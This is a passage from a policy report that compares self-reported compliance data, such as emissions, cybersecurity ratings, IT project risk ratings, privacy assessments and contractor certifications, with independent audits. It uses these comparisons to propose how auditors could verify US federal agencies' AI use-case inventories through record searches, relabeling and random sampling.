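*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the toxic chemical releases that plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory with readings from the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) air monitors. Plants had reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar drops. This comparison is rougher than a back-check because a monitor picks up pollution from all nearby sources, not just the plants that report.

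De Marchi and Hamilton also checked the first digits of the reported numbers. In many naturally occurring datasets, about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. The monitors' readings for lead and nitric acid followed a similar pattern, but the plants' reports for those two chemicals did not. De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that the plants were not reporting accurate estimates. This doesn't show whether anyone lied, since staff who guess or round their figures can also distort the digits.

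Inaccurate reporting can improve. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014), Zahren, Iverson and colleagues applied the same kind of digit test to lead data over time. They call the improvement a puzzle.

### Methane leaks seen from the air

Oil and gas companies in British Columbia, Canada, must search their sites for methane leaks, repair any they find and report the results. Crews usually search with handheld infrared cameras. According to the companies' reports for 2020 to 2022, three surveys a year cut detected emissions by about half at sites where crews did all the required surveys.

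Wilde, Tyner and Johnson (2025), in *The Efficacy of Methane Leak Detection and Repair (LDAR) Programs in Practice*, compared these reports with measurements from a plane that flew over about 500 sites in the fall of 2021. The plane measured 12 times as much methane as the crews had reported at the same sites. Much of this came from engines and deliberate venting, which the crews weren't supposed to look for. After Wilde and colleagues cautiously excluded those sources, the plane's measurements were still four times what the crews had reported.

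The companies could have produced this gap without lying. The crews found many small leaks from valves and connectors, while the plane found fewer but larger sources. Each method missed much of what the other detected, so a company could report every leak its crew found and still give a very misleading account of its emissions.

The rules allowed an even weaker check at some well sites, where workers could just look, listen and sniff for leaks. These surveys found no leaks at 97% of sites. The company could truthfully report that it had done the survey and found no leaks, much as an agency can truthfully answer "yes" after a weak test.

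Wilde and colleagues also show how much a compliance rate depends on an accurate list of which facilities must report. An earlier analysis found that only 28% of facilities did all their required surveys in 2020, but it used an official list that included facilities that were no longer active. When Wilde and colleagues used production records to identify the active ones, the 2020 rate rose to 64%. By 2022 the rate had reached 86%, but 28% of compressor stations, which can be major sources of methane, still submitted no surveys.

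Emissions can also vary widely from one well to the next. In *Quantifying Methane Emissions from Oil Fields in the Central Valley of CA*, Finnegan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) measured methane from 172 oil wells in two fields. On average, wells that vented gas through an open pipe emitted about 100 times as much methane as wells with equipment to collect the gas.

Fewer than 6% of the wells produced at least half of the methane, so an inspector who picked 20 wells at random would have about a 31% chance of missing all of the worst emitters. If a few AI systems cause most of the harm, a small random audit of an agency's inventory could easily miss them too.

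National comparisons also show large gaps, as the flights over British Columbia did, but they test the government's estimates rather than individual companies' reports. Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues (2024) found about three times as much methane across six regions as official estimates predicted, in *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements*. They have since corrected the paper, so the exact multiple may have changed. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, put national emissions at more than four times the EPA's estimate in *New data show US oil gas methane emissions over four times higher*.

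In the parts of Pennsylvania and Colorado that Sherwin's team surveyed, measured emissions matched the EPA's estimates or fell below them, according to Technology Networks' *Methane Emissions From US Fossil Fuel Facilities Are Nearly Three Times Higher*. Anyone who applied the national multiple to those regions would have unfairly accused their operators of underreporting.

### When companies confess

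The best evidence for self-reporting comes from companies that voluntarily report their own violations. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short studied companies that did this with the EPA and promised to police themselves. These companies later complied better with the rules and improved their environmental performance. Regulators had shifted enforcement efforts away from them, which Toffel and Short concluded was justified.

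Their result is consistent with the Gujarat findings. Auditors in Gujarat had a financial reason to report good news, whereas the American companies admitted violations that the regulator might never have discovered. The companies that volunteered were probably also better managed than others to begin with, so requiring all companies to disclose violations might not produce the same improvement.

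For AI inventories, the closest equivalent is an agency that admits its safeguards are unfinished before anyone asks. Toffel and Short's findings suggest that such an agency may deserve some leniency, at least if it commits to a plan for finishing the safeguards, but they don't support trusting an agency that reports no problems.

### How far the comparison carries

The safeguards in an AI inventory are harder to measure than emissions. Two competent crews sampling the same chimney at the same time should get nearly the same number, because instruments measure emissions in standard units. But two competent auditors could read the monitoring protocols for Mobile Fortify, the facial recognition app, and disagree about whether they are "sufficient", because OMB has not defined the word. Duflo and colleagues calculated a 29-point gap for pollution, but nobody could calculate one for monitoring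 until someone decided what counts as sufficient.

The statistical tests are also hard to apply to AI self-reports. Ghanem and Zhang needed years of daily pollution figures to find a break at the cut-off, but OMB's form mostly collects multiple-choice answers. Canada's algorithmic impact assessments are more promising because they produce scores, and a cluster just below the cut-off for stricter safeguards would be a warning sign. But by 2024 departments had published far too few assessments for such a test, and scores can cluster simply because of the scoring rules.

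Other parts of an AI report are more like emissions because an auditor can check them independently. The auditor can confirm that a system exists, use login records to see whether anyone uses it, and check the contract for the date, the price and a description of what the agency bought. The auditor can also measure the system's error rate. Suppose the fictional Farm Relief Agency reports that Claim Screener wrongly flags 4% of honest claims as fraudulent. If an auditor runs 500 old claims known to be honest through the system and it flags 60 of them, the rate is 12%. Chance could move that figure by about 3 points either way, which isn't enough to explain the difference.

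Even the error rate is less reliable than a chimney reading. To calculate it, the auditor has to know which old claims were honest, and the agency may have decided that partly from Claim Screener's scores. The rate could also change if next year's claims come from different crops or regions.

Automatic reporting could help with simpler facts, such as how many searches officers run each month. As in China, it would prevent officials from editing the numbers before they reach headquarters. But it would work only for systems already connected to it, and only if nobody tampered with the logs.

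Measurement from outside is the hardest part of pollution monitoring to replicate in AI oversight. The plane over British Columbia could detect methane that no company had reported, without searching the companies' files. Software emits nothing that an outsider can measure from a distance, so an auditor looking for an unlisted AI system will usually need the agency's own contracts, network logs or staff, and the agency controls access to all of them.

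## Privacy, security and IT reports compared with independent reviews

Federal agencies also report on their own cybersecurity, technology projects and privacy protections, and auditors have often assessed the same work. These reports resemble AI inventories in that many come from the same offices, OMB sets most of the rules, and an agency that admits to a problem usually makes more work for itself.

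### Two ratings of the same security programs

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires two assessments of each agency's security every year. The chief information officer sends OMB figures such as the share of systems that require more than a password to log in. Separately, the agency's inspector general or an outside auditor judges whether the security program is effective, following the *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) from OMB and CIGIE, the inspectors general's council. AI inventories do not get a yearly independent evaluation.

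GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024) gives both results for 23 large civilian agencies in fiscal year 2022. The agencies had 6,218 systems between them and reported these figures:

| Measure | Share of systems, as reported by agencies |
|---|---|
| An official has authorized the system to operate | 96% |
| Users need more than a password to log in | 85% |
| The system encrypts stored data | 79% |
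| The agency has tested its plan for responding to an attack | 76% |
| Automated tests have checked the security controls | 20% |
| A friendly team has simulated an attack | 5% |

The inspectors general rated 15 of the 23 programs ineffective.

The two results could both be accurate because they measure different things. The 96% at the top of the table counts signed authorizations. An official authorizes a system by formally accepting its risks, and can do so even if the system has serious weaknesses. The agencies also openly reported that they had rarely tested their defenses, with simulated attacks on only 318 systems.

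The inspectors general also apply a demanding standard. To be rated effective, a program normally has to reach the fourth of five levels, where the agency measures how well its policies work and makes changes as a result. A program at the third level can therefore be rated "not effective" even though staff follow its policies consistently, because the agency lacks good measurements of how well those policies work.

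The CIOs' figures can mislead even when every answer is true, because they count each system equally. Officials at one agency gave GAO the example of an agency with nine single-server systems that encrypt stored data and a tenth system of 100,000 devices that don't. That agency could truthfully report that 90% of its systems encrypt stored data, although only about 0.01% of its machines do. A count of AI use cases with safeguards would have the same weakness. An agency with safeguards for nine small pilots, but none for a fraud detector that scores every claim the agency receives, could report that 90% of its use cases have safeguards.

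Some answers are probably wrong. Officials told GAO that they often had to guess what a measure meant, which can lead to inaccurate reports. GAO also chose six agencies with good security scores, asked their officials which practices had helped, and checked the answers with the inspectors general. It dropped one of the six because that agency's inspector general noted inconsistencies.

The second rating is also an imperfect measure. In 2022 the EPA scored a three in all five areas of security, and its inspector general rated the program effective. Energy, Interior and the Treasury each scored at least as high in every area, but their inspectors general rated their programs ineffective. The guidance allows this because inspectors general can consider an agency's circumstances. GAO had asked OMB for a more precise overall scale, but OMB thought the existing one was good enough.

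White House ratings from a few years earlier were more favorable. PubKGroup's *Government's Annual Cyber Report Shows Improvements Across the Board* describes a report in which 72 agencies were "managing risk", up from 33 in fiscal 2017. Inspectors general rated at most eight of the 23 large civilian agencies effective in any year from 2017 to 2022. The White House count included many small agencies, so the two trends aren't strictly comparable.

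More recent evaluations show that an independent rating doesn't guarantee improvement. In fiscal 2025, auditors rated the Department of Health and Human Services "Not Effective" for the sixth year in a row, according to its inspector general's office. Auditors made 19 recommendations to the Department of Veterans Affairs, many about problems they had raised before, and the department did not concur, ExecutiveGov reported. The Small Business Administration had written security policies but hadn't consistently put them into practice, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA)*. The agency fell below the baseline in nine of ten areas but earned the top rating for responding to incidents, FedScoop reported.

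The EPA did better. Its inspector general's office (EPA OIG) rated it at the fourth level overall in fiscal 2025, and on 19 of 25 individual measures, but still found gaps in preventing data loss, managing suppliers and training staff.

### When CIOs rate their own projects

The Federal IT Dashboard is a public website where OMB has published information about major technology projects since 2009. Each agency's CIO rates its projects from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk), and the website converts the ratings to red, yellow or green. Like the risk labels in AI inventories, these ratings are judgments by agency officials that can bring extra scrutiny.

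GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Consider Risks When Rating Their Major Investments* (2016) re-rated 95 projects at 15 agencies, all of which planned to spend at least 80% of that year's budget on development. It used the agencies' ratings from April 2015, the month the audit began, to keep the audit from influencing them.

The auditors started with each project's risk register, a list in which its managers record what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much damage it would do. They turned those entries into a score, then took account of costs, delays, briefings to review boards and earlier audits. Their ratings matched the CIOs' for 22 projects, showed more risk for 60 and showed less for 13. The full comparison follows from the counts GAO gives for each color:

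| CIO's rating | GAO green | GAO yellow | GAO red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 10 | 28 | 23 | 61 |
| Yellow | 5 | 8 | 9 | 22 |
| Red | 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 15 | 44 | 36 | 95 |

Nextgov's *Agency CIOs Undercount 'High-Risk' IT Projects, GAO Says* (2016) described the CIOs as too optimistic about their projects. The table suggests a bigger problem, that a green rating was almost useless as evidence. CIOs gave green ratings to 67% of the projects that GAO also considered green and to 64% of those it considered red. The ratio of these rates is about 1.04, barely above the ratio of 1 that would make a green rating completely uninformative. The ratio is imprecise because GAO's green group had only 15 projects, but the CIOs clearly weren't separating projects the way GAO did.

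GAO's ratings could be wrong too, because they rely on risk registers that agencies write themselves. Homeland Security officials said that managers sometimes exaggerate a risk to get their superiors' attention. CIOs may also know things that aren't in the register. The Treasury's CIO rated a payment system green because it was well run and had kept earlier risks under control, while GAO rated it red because 20 of its 26 listed risks had high scores. GAO didn't check which projects later failed or ran over budget, which would be the best way to settle such disagreements.

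The Defense Department also used a different scale. It regarded all its major projects as inherently risky and rated them relative to one another. Its projects accounted for 19 of the 60 understated ratings. Without Defense, GAO still found more risk than the CIO in 41 of 70 projects, or 59%.

### Why the ratings differed

Agencies had not updated 40 of the 95 ratings in April 2015, and GAO agreed with only five of those. But it also agreed with only 17 (31%) of the 55 that agencies had updated, so outdated ratings can't explain most of the disagreement.

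Six agencies, including Veterans Affairs, also rated projects on whether they had a process for managing risks, such as an up-to-date register and plans to deal with each risk, instead of on how serious the risks were. A project that was about to fail could therefore get a good rating if its risks were carefully documented. GAO's ratings matched the CIOs' for only two of the 14 projects at these agencies. Most of the safeguard questions on OMB's AI form have the same weakness.

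Agencies could also avoid a rating by reclassifying a project. In 2013, GAO found that the Energy Department had reclassified several supercomputers from information technology to facilities, and that Commerce had reclassified its satellite ground systems. Both changes removed the projects from the Dashboard, although GAO considered them clearly IT. Both departments disagreed with GAO's recommendation to classify them as IT again. An agency can similarly remove a tool from the AI inventory by deciding that it isn't AI.

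GAO made 25 recommendations in 2016. Agencies had fully implemented 14 of them by December 2018, according to GAO's *Improving the Management of IT Acquisitions and Operations*.

### The ratings ten years later

In October 2026, GAO published another comparison, of 53 projects. GAO's *IT Dashboard* found that the auditors' ratings matched the CIOs' for 27 projects, showed more risk for 24 and less risk for two. The projects came from 12 agencies, and each planned to spend at least $35 million on development, according to Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Finds Federal IT Risk Ratings Understated* (2026). The auditors again relied on the agencies' risk registers.

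| | 2016 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 95 | 53 |
| GAO agreed with the CIO | 23% | 51% |
| GAO found more risk | 63% | 45% |
| GAO found less risk | 14% | 4% |
| Share of disagreements where the CIO's rating was lower-risk | 82% | 92% |

Agreement more than doubled, which is encouraging, although GAO chose the two samples differently. Of the 26 remaining errors, 24 understated risk, a split that would be very unlikely if CIOs had been equally likely to overstate and understate it. This doesn't prove dishonesty, since project managers tend to be optimistic and an outdated rating will usually miss new problems.

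Veterans Affairs had the worst results, rating all six of its projects less risky than GAO did. It gave four of them the lowest possible risk rating. The department told GAO that it had since restructured the six projects and spread their functions and risks across other projects, Bureaucracy Times reported. It promised to trace those risks and review the ratings by the end of 2026. The restructuring makes the original ratings harder to check, though it may have been sensible.

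Agencies had let 21 of the 53 ratings go out of date under their own procedures. HHS, which accounted for nine of them, said that layoffs in April 2025 had affected the responsible team during an update. *CIOs often underestimated investment risks on IT dashboard, GAO says* (Bracken, 2026) reports that GAO made 17 recommendations to nine agencies. Five agreed with all of theirs, while Commerce and Defense disagreed.

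By law, OMB and the agency must review a project that is rated high risk for four quarters in a row. That gives a CIO a reason to choose a lower rating, but agencies often don't comply with the requirement. GAO found that five agencies with such projects had done no review, and three others had done reviews that didn't cover what the law specifies.

OMB announced in April 2026 that it would retire the Dashboard and replace it with a simpler system, but gave no date. Bracken reported that then-federal CIO Greg Barbaccia called the existing process costly and inefficient. The decision has some merit, because unreliable ratings can do more harm than good if people trust them. But a new website would have the same problem if CIOs kept rating projects in the same way. OMB didn't answer GAO's questions about the change. That September, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration also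 failed to engage with a GAO audit of data protection, according to Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*.

### Privacy impact assessments

In a privacy impact assessment, an agency explains what personal information a system collects, why it needs the information, who will receive it and how the agency will protect it. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires the agency to write one before it develops or buys technology that handles identifiable information about the public. The agency's CIO or another senior official then reviews the assessment, but no one outside the agency has to approve it. Under OMB's guidance, the reviewer can't be the person who wrote the assessment or the one buying the system.

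The agency must publish its privacy assessment where practicable, so the public can read and challenge its claims. This is an advantage over the AI impact assessments that OMB now requires. Privacy assessments have also exposed gaps in AI inventories, as with the border agency's facial recognition service.

The quality of these assessments depends heavily on who writes them. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, 2008) compares two departments that were adopting similar technology at about the same time. The State Department planned to put radio chips that a nearby device could read without contact in passports, and Homeland Security planned to put them in the entry forms of some foreign visitors.

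State's assessment was brief and largely passed over the risk that strangers could read the chips. The department added protections, including shielding in the passport cover, only after widespread public criticism. Homeland Security examined the risks in much more detail. Its chips would carry a number that was meaningless without access to a government database, so a stranger who read the chip would not learn the visitor's name.

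Bamberger and Mulligan attributed the difference mainly to people and organization. Homeland Security had a privacy officer whose position Congress had created, privacy specialists working inside the visitor program and an outside advisory committee. State had nothing as strong. Two cases can't establish how much each feature mattered, but they show that the same legal duty can produce a serious analysis in one department and a formality in another.

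GAO's 2022 report *Dedicated Leadership Can Improve Programs and Address Challenges* covers privacy programs at 24 large agencies. Most had written basic privacy policies, including policies for impact assessments, but many had not fully included privacy in their wider risk management plans or had not made sure that privacy officials had a say before a system went into use. GAO made more than 60 recommendations. It also suggested that Congress require a dedicated senior privacy official at agencies without one, since many existing officials, like most chief AI officers, also had other jobs.

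That review mostly compared policies with good practice, so it couldn't establish how often agencies ignored their policies. In September 2023, Homeland Security's inspector general looked more directly at practice, examining how three of the department's agencies used phone location data. Brokers buy this data from ordinary apps and resell it, so officers can follow a phone's movements without asking the phone company. The border agency, ICE and the Secret Service had all used such data without an approved privacy assessment.

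The inspector general blamed weak controls in the three agencies, but also found that the department's privacy office had not enforced its own rules. Bamberger and Mulligan had praised the same office 15 years earlier. A strong privacy office can evidently produce good assessments of the programs that come to it and still miss or tolerate those that don't.

ICE refused to stop using the data while it finished the assessment, arguing that the data helped its investigations. Earlier in 2023, the inspector general found that ICE had also used cell-site simulators, which imitate phone towers to locate phones, before it had an approved assessment. OMB's AI rules have a similar weakness because they rely on each agency to switch off its own non-compliant systems.

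### What the FBI's files contained

The FBI's surveillance applications come closer to AI safeguard reports in one respect, because staff formally vouch for a list of facts and are supposed to keep the evidence. To secretly monitor someone in a national security case, the FBI applies to a special court under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The judge normally hears only from the government.

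In 2001, after the court complained about errors, the FBI began requiring agents to compile a Woods file, which contains a document supporting every factual statement in the application. The agent and a supervisor then confirm that they have checked the file.

In March 2020, the Justice Department's inspector general reported on a sample of 29 applications from eight FBI field offices. The FBI could not find the file for four of them. The auditors compared the other 25 with their files and found that every one contained statements its file contradicted or didn't adequately support. The applications averaged about 20 such problems each, and the worst had about 65.

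A statement with no support in the file may still be true, because the agent may have had a good source and failed to include it. The department later reviewed the 29 applications itself and reported 209 errors to the court, of which it considered only four material. That is much less alarming than the auditors' first count, but the department was judging the importance of its own mistakes.

The confirmations were unreliable. Even on the more generous count, the applications contained an average of seven errors each, although two people had vouched for each file. A second signature adds little if the supervisor trusts the agent and signs without reading the documents. OMB's rules for AI impact assessments similarly rely on an internal reviewer and a named person who accepts the risk.

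Lawyers from the FBI and the Justice Department already regularly reviewed a selection of the FBI's files. The inspector general looked at 42 of these reviews and found that 39 had identified problems, about 390 in total. But FBI headquarters had not used the results to look for patterns.

The field offices also knew in advance which applications the lawyers would review, and staff were expected to have the supporting documents ready. The reviews could therefore show whether an agent could find evidence after going to court, but not whether the agent had checked the facts first. An auditor who told an agency a month ahead which AI system to prepare would have the same problem.

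In its final report in September 2021, the inspector general counted more than 400 cases in which the FBI had not followed its procedures in the 29 applications. The inspector general also reported that files were missing or incomplete for at least 183 of the more than 7,000 applications since 2015. The FBI had found most of these itself, once it had to inventory all its files.

### Companies that certify themselves

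Governments also rely on companies to certify themselves. From 2000 to 2015, American companies could receive personal data from Europe by declaring each year that they followed a set of privacy principles called Safe Harbor. The US Commerce Department kept a list of these companies but did little to check their declarations.

Some companies did not even keep up the declaration. When the consultancy Galexia went through the list in 2008, it found hundreds of entries that were out of date or didn't meet basic requirements, and about 200 companies that claimed to be members but weren't. In January 2014, the Federal Trade Commission settled with 12 companies, including three professional football teams, that had continued to advertise their membership after letting it lapse. These false claims were unusually easy to detect, because anyone could compare a company's website with the official list.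 Checking whether current members protected people's data would have taken much more work. Europe's highest court struck down the arrangement in 2015, mainly over surveillance by the US government.

The Defense Department had more at stake because its contractors hold information about weapons and military operations that foreign governments want to steal. From the end of 2017, contractors with sensitive unclassified information had to meet 110 security requirements. They confirmed their own compliance, largely by signing the contract.

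In 2019, the department's inspector general visited a sample of contractors and found that they weren't consistently using basic protections, such as strong passwords and a second proof of identity at login. The department responded at the end of 2020 by requiring contractors to calculate and submit a score. A company that meets every requirement scores 110. Each unmet requirement subtracts one, three or five points, and the lowest possible score is −203.

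Those scores were still self-reported, and one lawsuit showed that they could be very wrong. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired calculated that the real score was −142 and that the company had implemented only 22% of the requirements. MORSECORP didn't correct its score until June 2023, three months after the government had sent it a subpoena. In 2025, it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

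The case shows what contractors risk. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's losses, and an employee who reports it can receive a share of the money recovered. Because the case involved only one company, it doesn't show how accurate the average score was.

### Outside certification for defense contractors

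The department decided that self-assessment wasn't enough for most companies with sensitive information. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program, or CMMC, has three levels:

| Level | Information the company holds | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | An outside assessment firm every three years; for some contracts, the company itself |
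| 3 | The most sensitive unclassified information | The same 110 and 24 more | An outside firm for the 110 and the Defense Department for the rest, every three years |

A senior official at the company must also confirm every year that it still complies. The original 2020 plan had five levels and required outside certification for all of them. The department scaled it back in 2021 after companies, especially small ones, complained about the cost.

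Assessing compliance is still expensive. The department estimated that a small company would spend about $6,000 on a Level 1 self-assessment and, over three years, about $37,000 on a Level 2 self-assessment or $105,000 on a Level 2 certification. These figures exclude the cost of the required security measures because the department assumed that companies had already put them in place under their contracts. For a company that had claimed to comply but hadn't, the total cost could be far higher.

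On these estimates, an outside assessment at Level 2 costs a small company about $68,000 more than a self-assessment. Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends on how many weaknesses the assessors find and how much damage they prevent, and nobody knows either number yet.

The department is introducing the program in stages. It has been adding self-assessments to new contracts since November 10, 2025. Outside certification at Level 2 was scheduled to become a normal condition for winning a contract starting November 10, 2026. Level 3 was to follow a year later, with full coverage in November 2028. The department expected about 77,000 companies to need the Level 2 certificate, so assessors will eventually have to complete more than 25,000 assessments a year.

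As in Gujarat under the old rules, the company chooses and pays its own assessor. CMMC has some protections against the leniency this encourages. Assessment firms need accreditation and can't certify a company they have recently advised, and the Defense Department can send its own team, whose result overrides the firm's. But the department doesn't assign assessors at random or tie their pay to accuracy. In January 2025, its inspector general found gaps in how it had authorized the first assessment firms.

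### The retreat from software attestations

The White House took the opposite approach to the software that civilian agencies buy. In 2020, Russian hackers broke into several federal agencies by hiding malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds. OMB responded in 2022 by telling agencies to use only software whose makers attested that they had followed secure development practices. A standard form, which a company's chief executive or a deputy had to sign, followed in 2024. A company could submit an approved outside assessment instead.

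In January 2026, Vought, who had also written the current AI memorandum, withdrew the requirement. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs from its suppliers, and can still ask for the form. A critic told CyberScoop that this was the "first major policy step back" on cybersecurity under Trump. Vought argued that the old policy was burdensome and unproven, and that it rewarded companies for paperwork when they should have been investing in security. He also objected that it treated every agency the same way and neglected the risks from insecure hardware.

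Vought had a point about the form, because a chief executive's signature is weak evidence of how programmers work. Companies with poor practices also had a strong reason to sign, since they could otherwise lose their federal customers. Still, the form had some value as a deterrent, because a false statement could lead to prosecution or a lawsuit. Every supplier also answered the same questions, so agencies did not have to write their own.

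The Defense Department had also concluded that companies' own statements weren't good enough, but it responded by sending in assessors. That costs more and would be hard to do for every product the government buys, from operating systems to scheduling apps. Outside checks for only the riskiest software would have cost less, but Vought's memorandum doesn't require even those. Agencies with skilled security staff may well use their new freedom to ask better questions than those on the form, but agencies without such staff can now buy software with less assurance than before and will probably be the least able to recognize a bad answer.

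## What verification would have to be added

Each of the four claims in an inventory needs its own check, and every check has a blind spot:

| Claim | Check | What the check would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The list is complete | Compare it with contracts, security authorizations, software licenses and network records | Tools that leave no trace in any of those records |
| Each description is correct | Watch a random sample of systems in use | Occasional uses that staff don't demonstrate |
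| Each label is correct | Have outsiders label a random sample without seeing the agency's answer | Mistakes that come from the definition itself |
| The safeguards exist | Read the test reports and monitoring results, then repeat some of the tests | Problems that begin after the next software update |

### Searching for unlisted systems

Agencies keep many records that reveal AI systems, for reasons unrelated to the inventory. Four kinds are especially useful:

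- Contract data show what the agency bought, from whom and for how much.
- Security authorizations cover systems that an official has approved for operation, including ones the agency built itself.
- Software licenses show which products staff can use and how many people have access.
- Network records show visits to AI websites, including free tools that nobody had to buy. Auditors need only the total for each office, so they don't have to follow individual employees' browsing.

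Searching these records for "artificial intelligence" would miss some AI contracts. FedScoop reported that the Small Business Administration's (SBA) deal with Palantir appeared in contracting documents as the "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp". To find a contract like that, an auditor would have to search for companies that sell AI, or for tasks that agencies often give to it, such as detecting fraud.

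When a match in these records suggests that the agency left something out, the auditor has to ask the agency about it, because the office may never have turned on the AI feature or the project may be exempt research. Suppose an auditor draws 100 of the Farm Relief Agency's software contracts at random and finds that 30 involve AI systems the agency must report. If 21 of those 30 are in the inventory, the estimated coverage of purchased AI is 70%, though with sampling error the true figure could be anywhere from about 52% to 83%. With a second list from a different source, such as network records, the auditor could also use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many systems are on neither.

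Auditors should start with the agencies that report little or no AI.

### Labeling systems a second time

Auditors can test whether an agency has labeled a system correctly by having two reviewers from outside the program label it separately. Each reviewer would examine the contract, watch staff use the system and look at records of what happened to its outputs. Each would then write a short description and decide whether the system is high-impact before seeing the agency's entry.

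The reviewers should review all 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then exempted. They should also get a random selection of other systems, including some that agencies labeled high-impact. If they saw only exempted systems, they could guess how the agency had classified each one.

Some disagreement is inevitable with a test as vague as "principal basis". Suppose the two reviewers agree with each other on 85 of 100 systems, and the agency agrees with each of them on about 83. Then the agency has done about as well as an outsider would, and OMB should clarify the definition before blaming anyone. If the agency agrees with them on only 60, and nearly all of its labels for the other 40 are too low, the definition isn't the main problem.

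A few agencies already review their high-impact labels. IRS policy lets a senior AI official override a finding that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, and calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses and waivers. That is better than leaving the decision to the program office. But the same official works for the agency that wants to use the AI, and can certify pilot projects to run without some safeguards.

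### Asking for results and repeating tests

OMB could make a "yes" about testing far more informative by requiring agencies to attach the test report. The report should include the software version, the date, the number of cases, the error rate and the name of whoever ran the test. For a "yes" about monitoring, the agency would attach its latest results.

IRS managers and data scientists said they had checked the quality of the data for their AI systems, but four of the five cases that the agency's inspector general examined had no testing documentation, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). Officials admitted that they had not made documentation a priority. The IRS also said it would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline.

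Five cases are too few to estimate a rate. Staff may have done the checks, but nobody can confirm or repeat them because the documents are missing. If OMB had required the reports, the IRS would have had to write them or admit that it had none.

Critics could reasonably object that this would just produce more paperwork, since an agency that can write a good compliance plan without building any safeguards can also write an impressive test report. Auditors should therefore repeat some of the tests themselves. For Claim Screener, the fraud detector, they would rerun a random sample of old claims. They should give little notice, so that staff can't prepare a particular system for the visit. OMB could also drop some of the vaguer questions, such as whether training is "sufficient", to make room for the attachments.

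An audit can be useful even if the AI system changes before the auditors finish. A vendor might replace the model behind Claim Screener twice in that time, but the audit can still establish whether the agency told the truth about the old version. For the current version, agencies should repeat their own tests whenever the model changes substantially, and auditors should check that they did. A test result for software the agency no longer runs shouldn't count as a "yes".

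### How many systems to check

Auditors can check whether agencies are making false statements about safeguards by examining a random sample of the 445 high-impact systems. If 5% of the systems, or 22, had a false attestation, an auditor who examined 56 at random, without picking any system twice, would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Estimating how many attestations are false takes a larger sample. CIGIE (2020), the inspectors general's guide to auditing federal spending data, uses this formula for an estimate within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence:

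sample size = 385 ÷ (1 + 384 ÷ number of systems)

Auditors would need to check 207 of the 445 systems. The figure of 385 is for a very large group and assumes that about half the answers could be wrong, which is the hardest rate to estimate precisely. If auditors expected an error rate of about 20%, they would need to check only 159 of the 445.

The sample size depends heavily on the question:

| Question | Systems in the group | Random sample needed |
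|---|---|---|
| Are any attestations false, if 5% are? | 445 | 56 |
| The same, if auditors recognize only half of the false ones | 445 | About 110 |
| What share is false, to within 5 points? | 445 | 207 |
| What share is false at Veterans Affairs, to within 5 points? | 215 | 139 |
| Are any ordinary systems mislabeled, if 1% are? | 3,056 | About 280 |

The last row covers entries that agencies neither marked as high-impact nor presumed to be. The second row matters because the sample of 56 works only if auditors recognize any false attestation they see, and a quick desk review might not be enough for that.

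These figures are also based on every high-impact system having an attestation to check, but as of the August tally of OMB's file, only 128 high-impact entries had answers about safeguards. Auditors checking only those answers would need to sample 50 to detect a problem affecting 5% of them, or 97 to estimate how common it is. The required sample doesn't shrink in proportion to the group, because precision depends mostly on the number of systems sampled.

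A sample of 56 is too small to estimate the size of the problem precisely. If six of the 56 attestations were false, the rate of false attestations across government could be from about 5% to 21%. The sample is also unsuitable for ranking agencies, because about 27 of the 56 systems would probably come from Veterans Affairs, while an agency with two or three systems might have none in the sample.

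Auditing a random sample of systems would give even the owners of obscure ones a reason to report honestly. Auditors would probably find more problems per week of work if they chose the systems that journalists already worry about, such as ELITE and Mobile Fortify. But they could infer little about other systems from a high error rate among these, and agencies could guess which systems they would choose.

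Random sampling's main weakness is that it will often miss the most dangerous system, because each of the 445 systems has only about a 13% chance of being in a sample of 56. Auditors should therefore always examine the few systems that could do the most harm and report those results separately from the random sample.

Sampling also limits the burden on agencies. Auditors would check systems already on the list, and about 87% of high-impact systems would have no audit in a given year. Requiring auditors to approve each system before launch, by contrast, would probably slow the adoption of useful AI. The burden would be more serious for a small office whose only AI specialist has to spend weeks answering an auditor's questions, so auditors should ask for existing records where they can.

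### The spending audits that Congress required

Congress has already required sample audits of agencies' self-reports on spending. The Digital Accountability and Transparency Act of 2014 (DATA Act) made agencies report their spending in a standard form for publication on USAspending.gov. According to POGO's *Government Earns Poor Grades for Spending Data Accuracy*, the law's supporters knew that agencies might struggle to do this, so they also required each inspector general to test a statistically valid sample of the data. Inspectors general published the results in 2017, 2019 and 2021.

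In the last round, auditors generally chose three months of data and checked whether the agency's reported totals matched its accounts. They then drew up to 385 rows at random and compared dozens of fields in each row with the original contracts, grants and financial records, counting the fields that were missing, late or wrong. Results from the sample made up 60% of the agency's quality score, and tests such as whether the agency had submitted everything on time made up the other 40%.

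The results seemed to improve over time:

| Round | Main result |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Most agencies' first submissions were not complete, timely or accurate |
| 2019 | 37 of 51 agencies had error rates below 20%, but 10 of the 37 had left out data |
| 2021 | 45 of 57 agencies earned one of the top two ratings |

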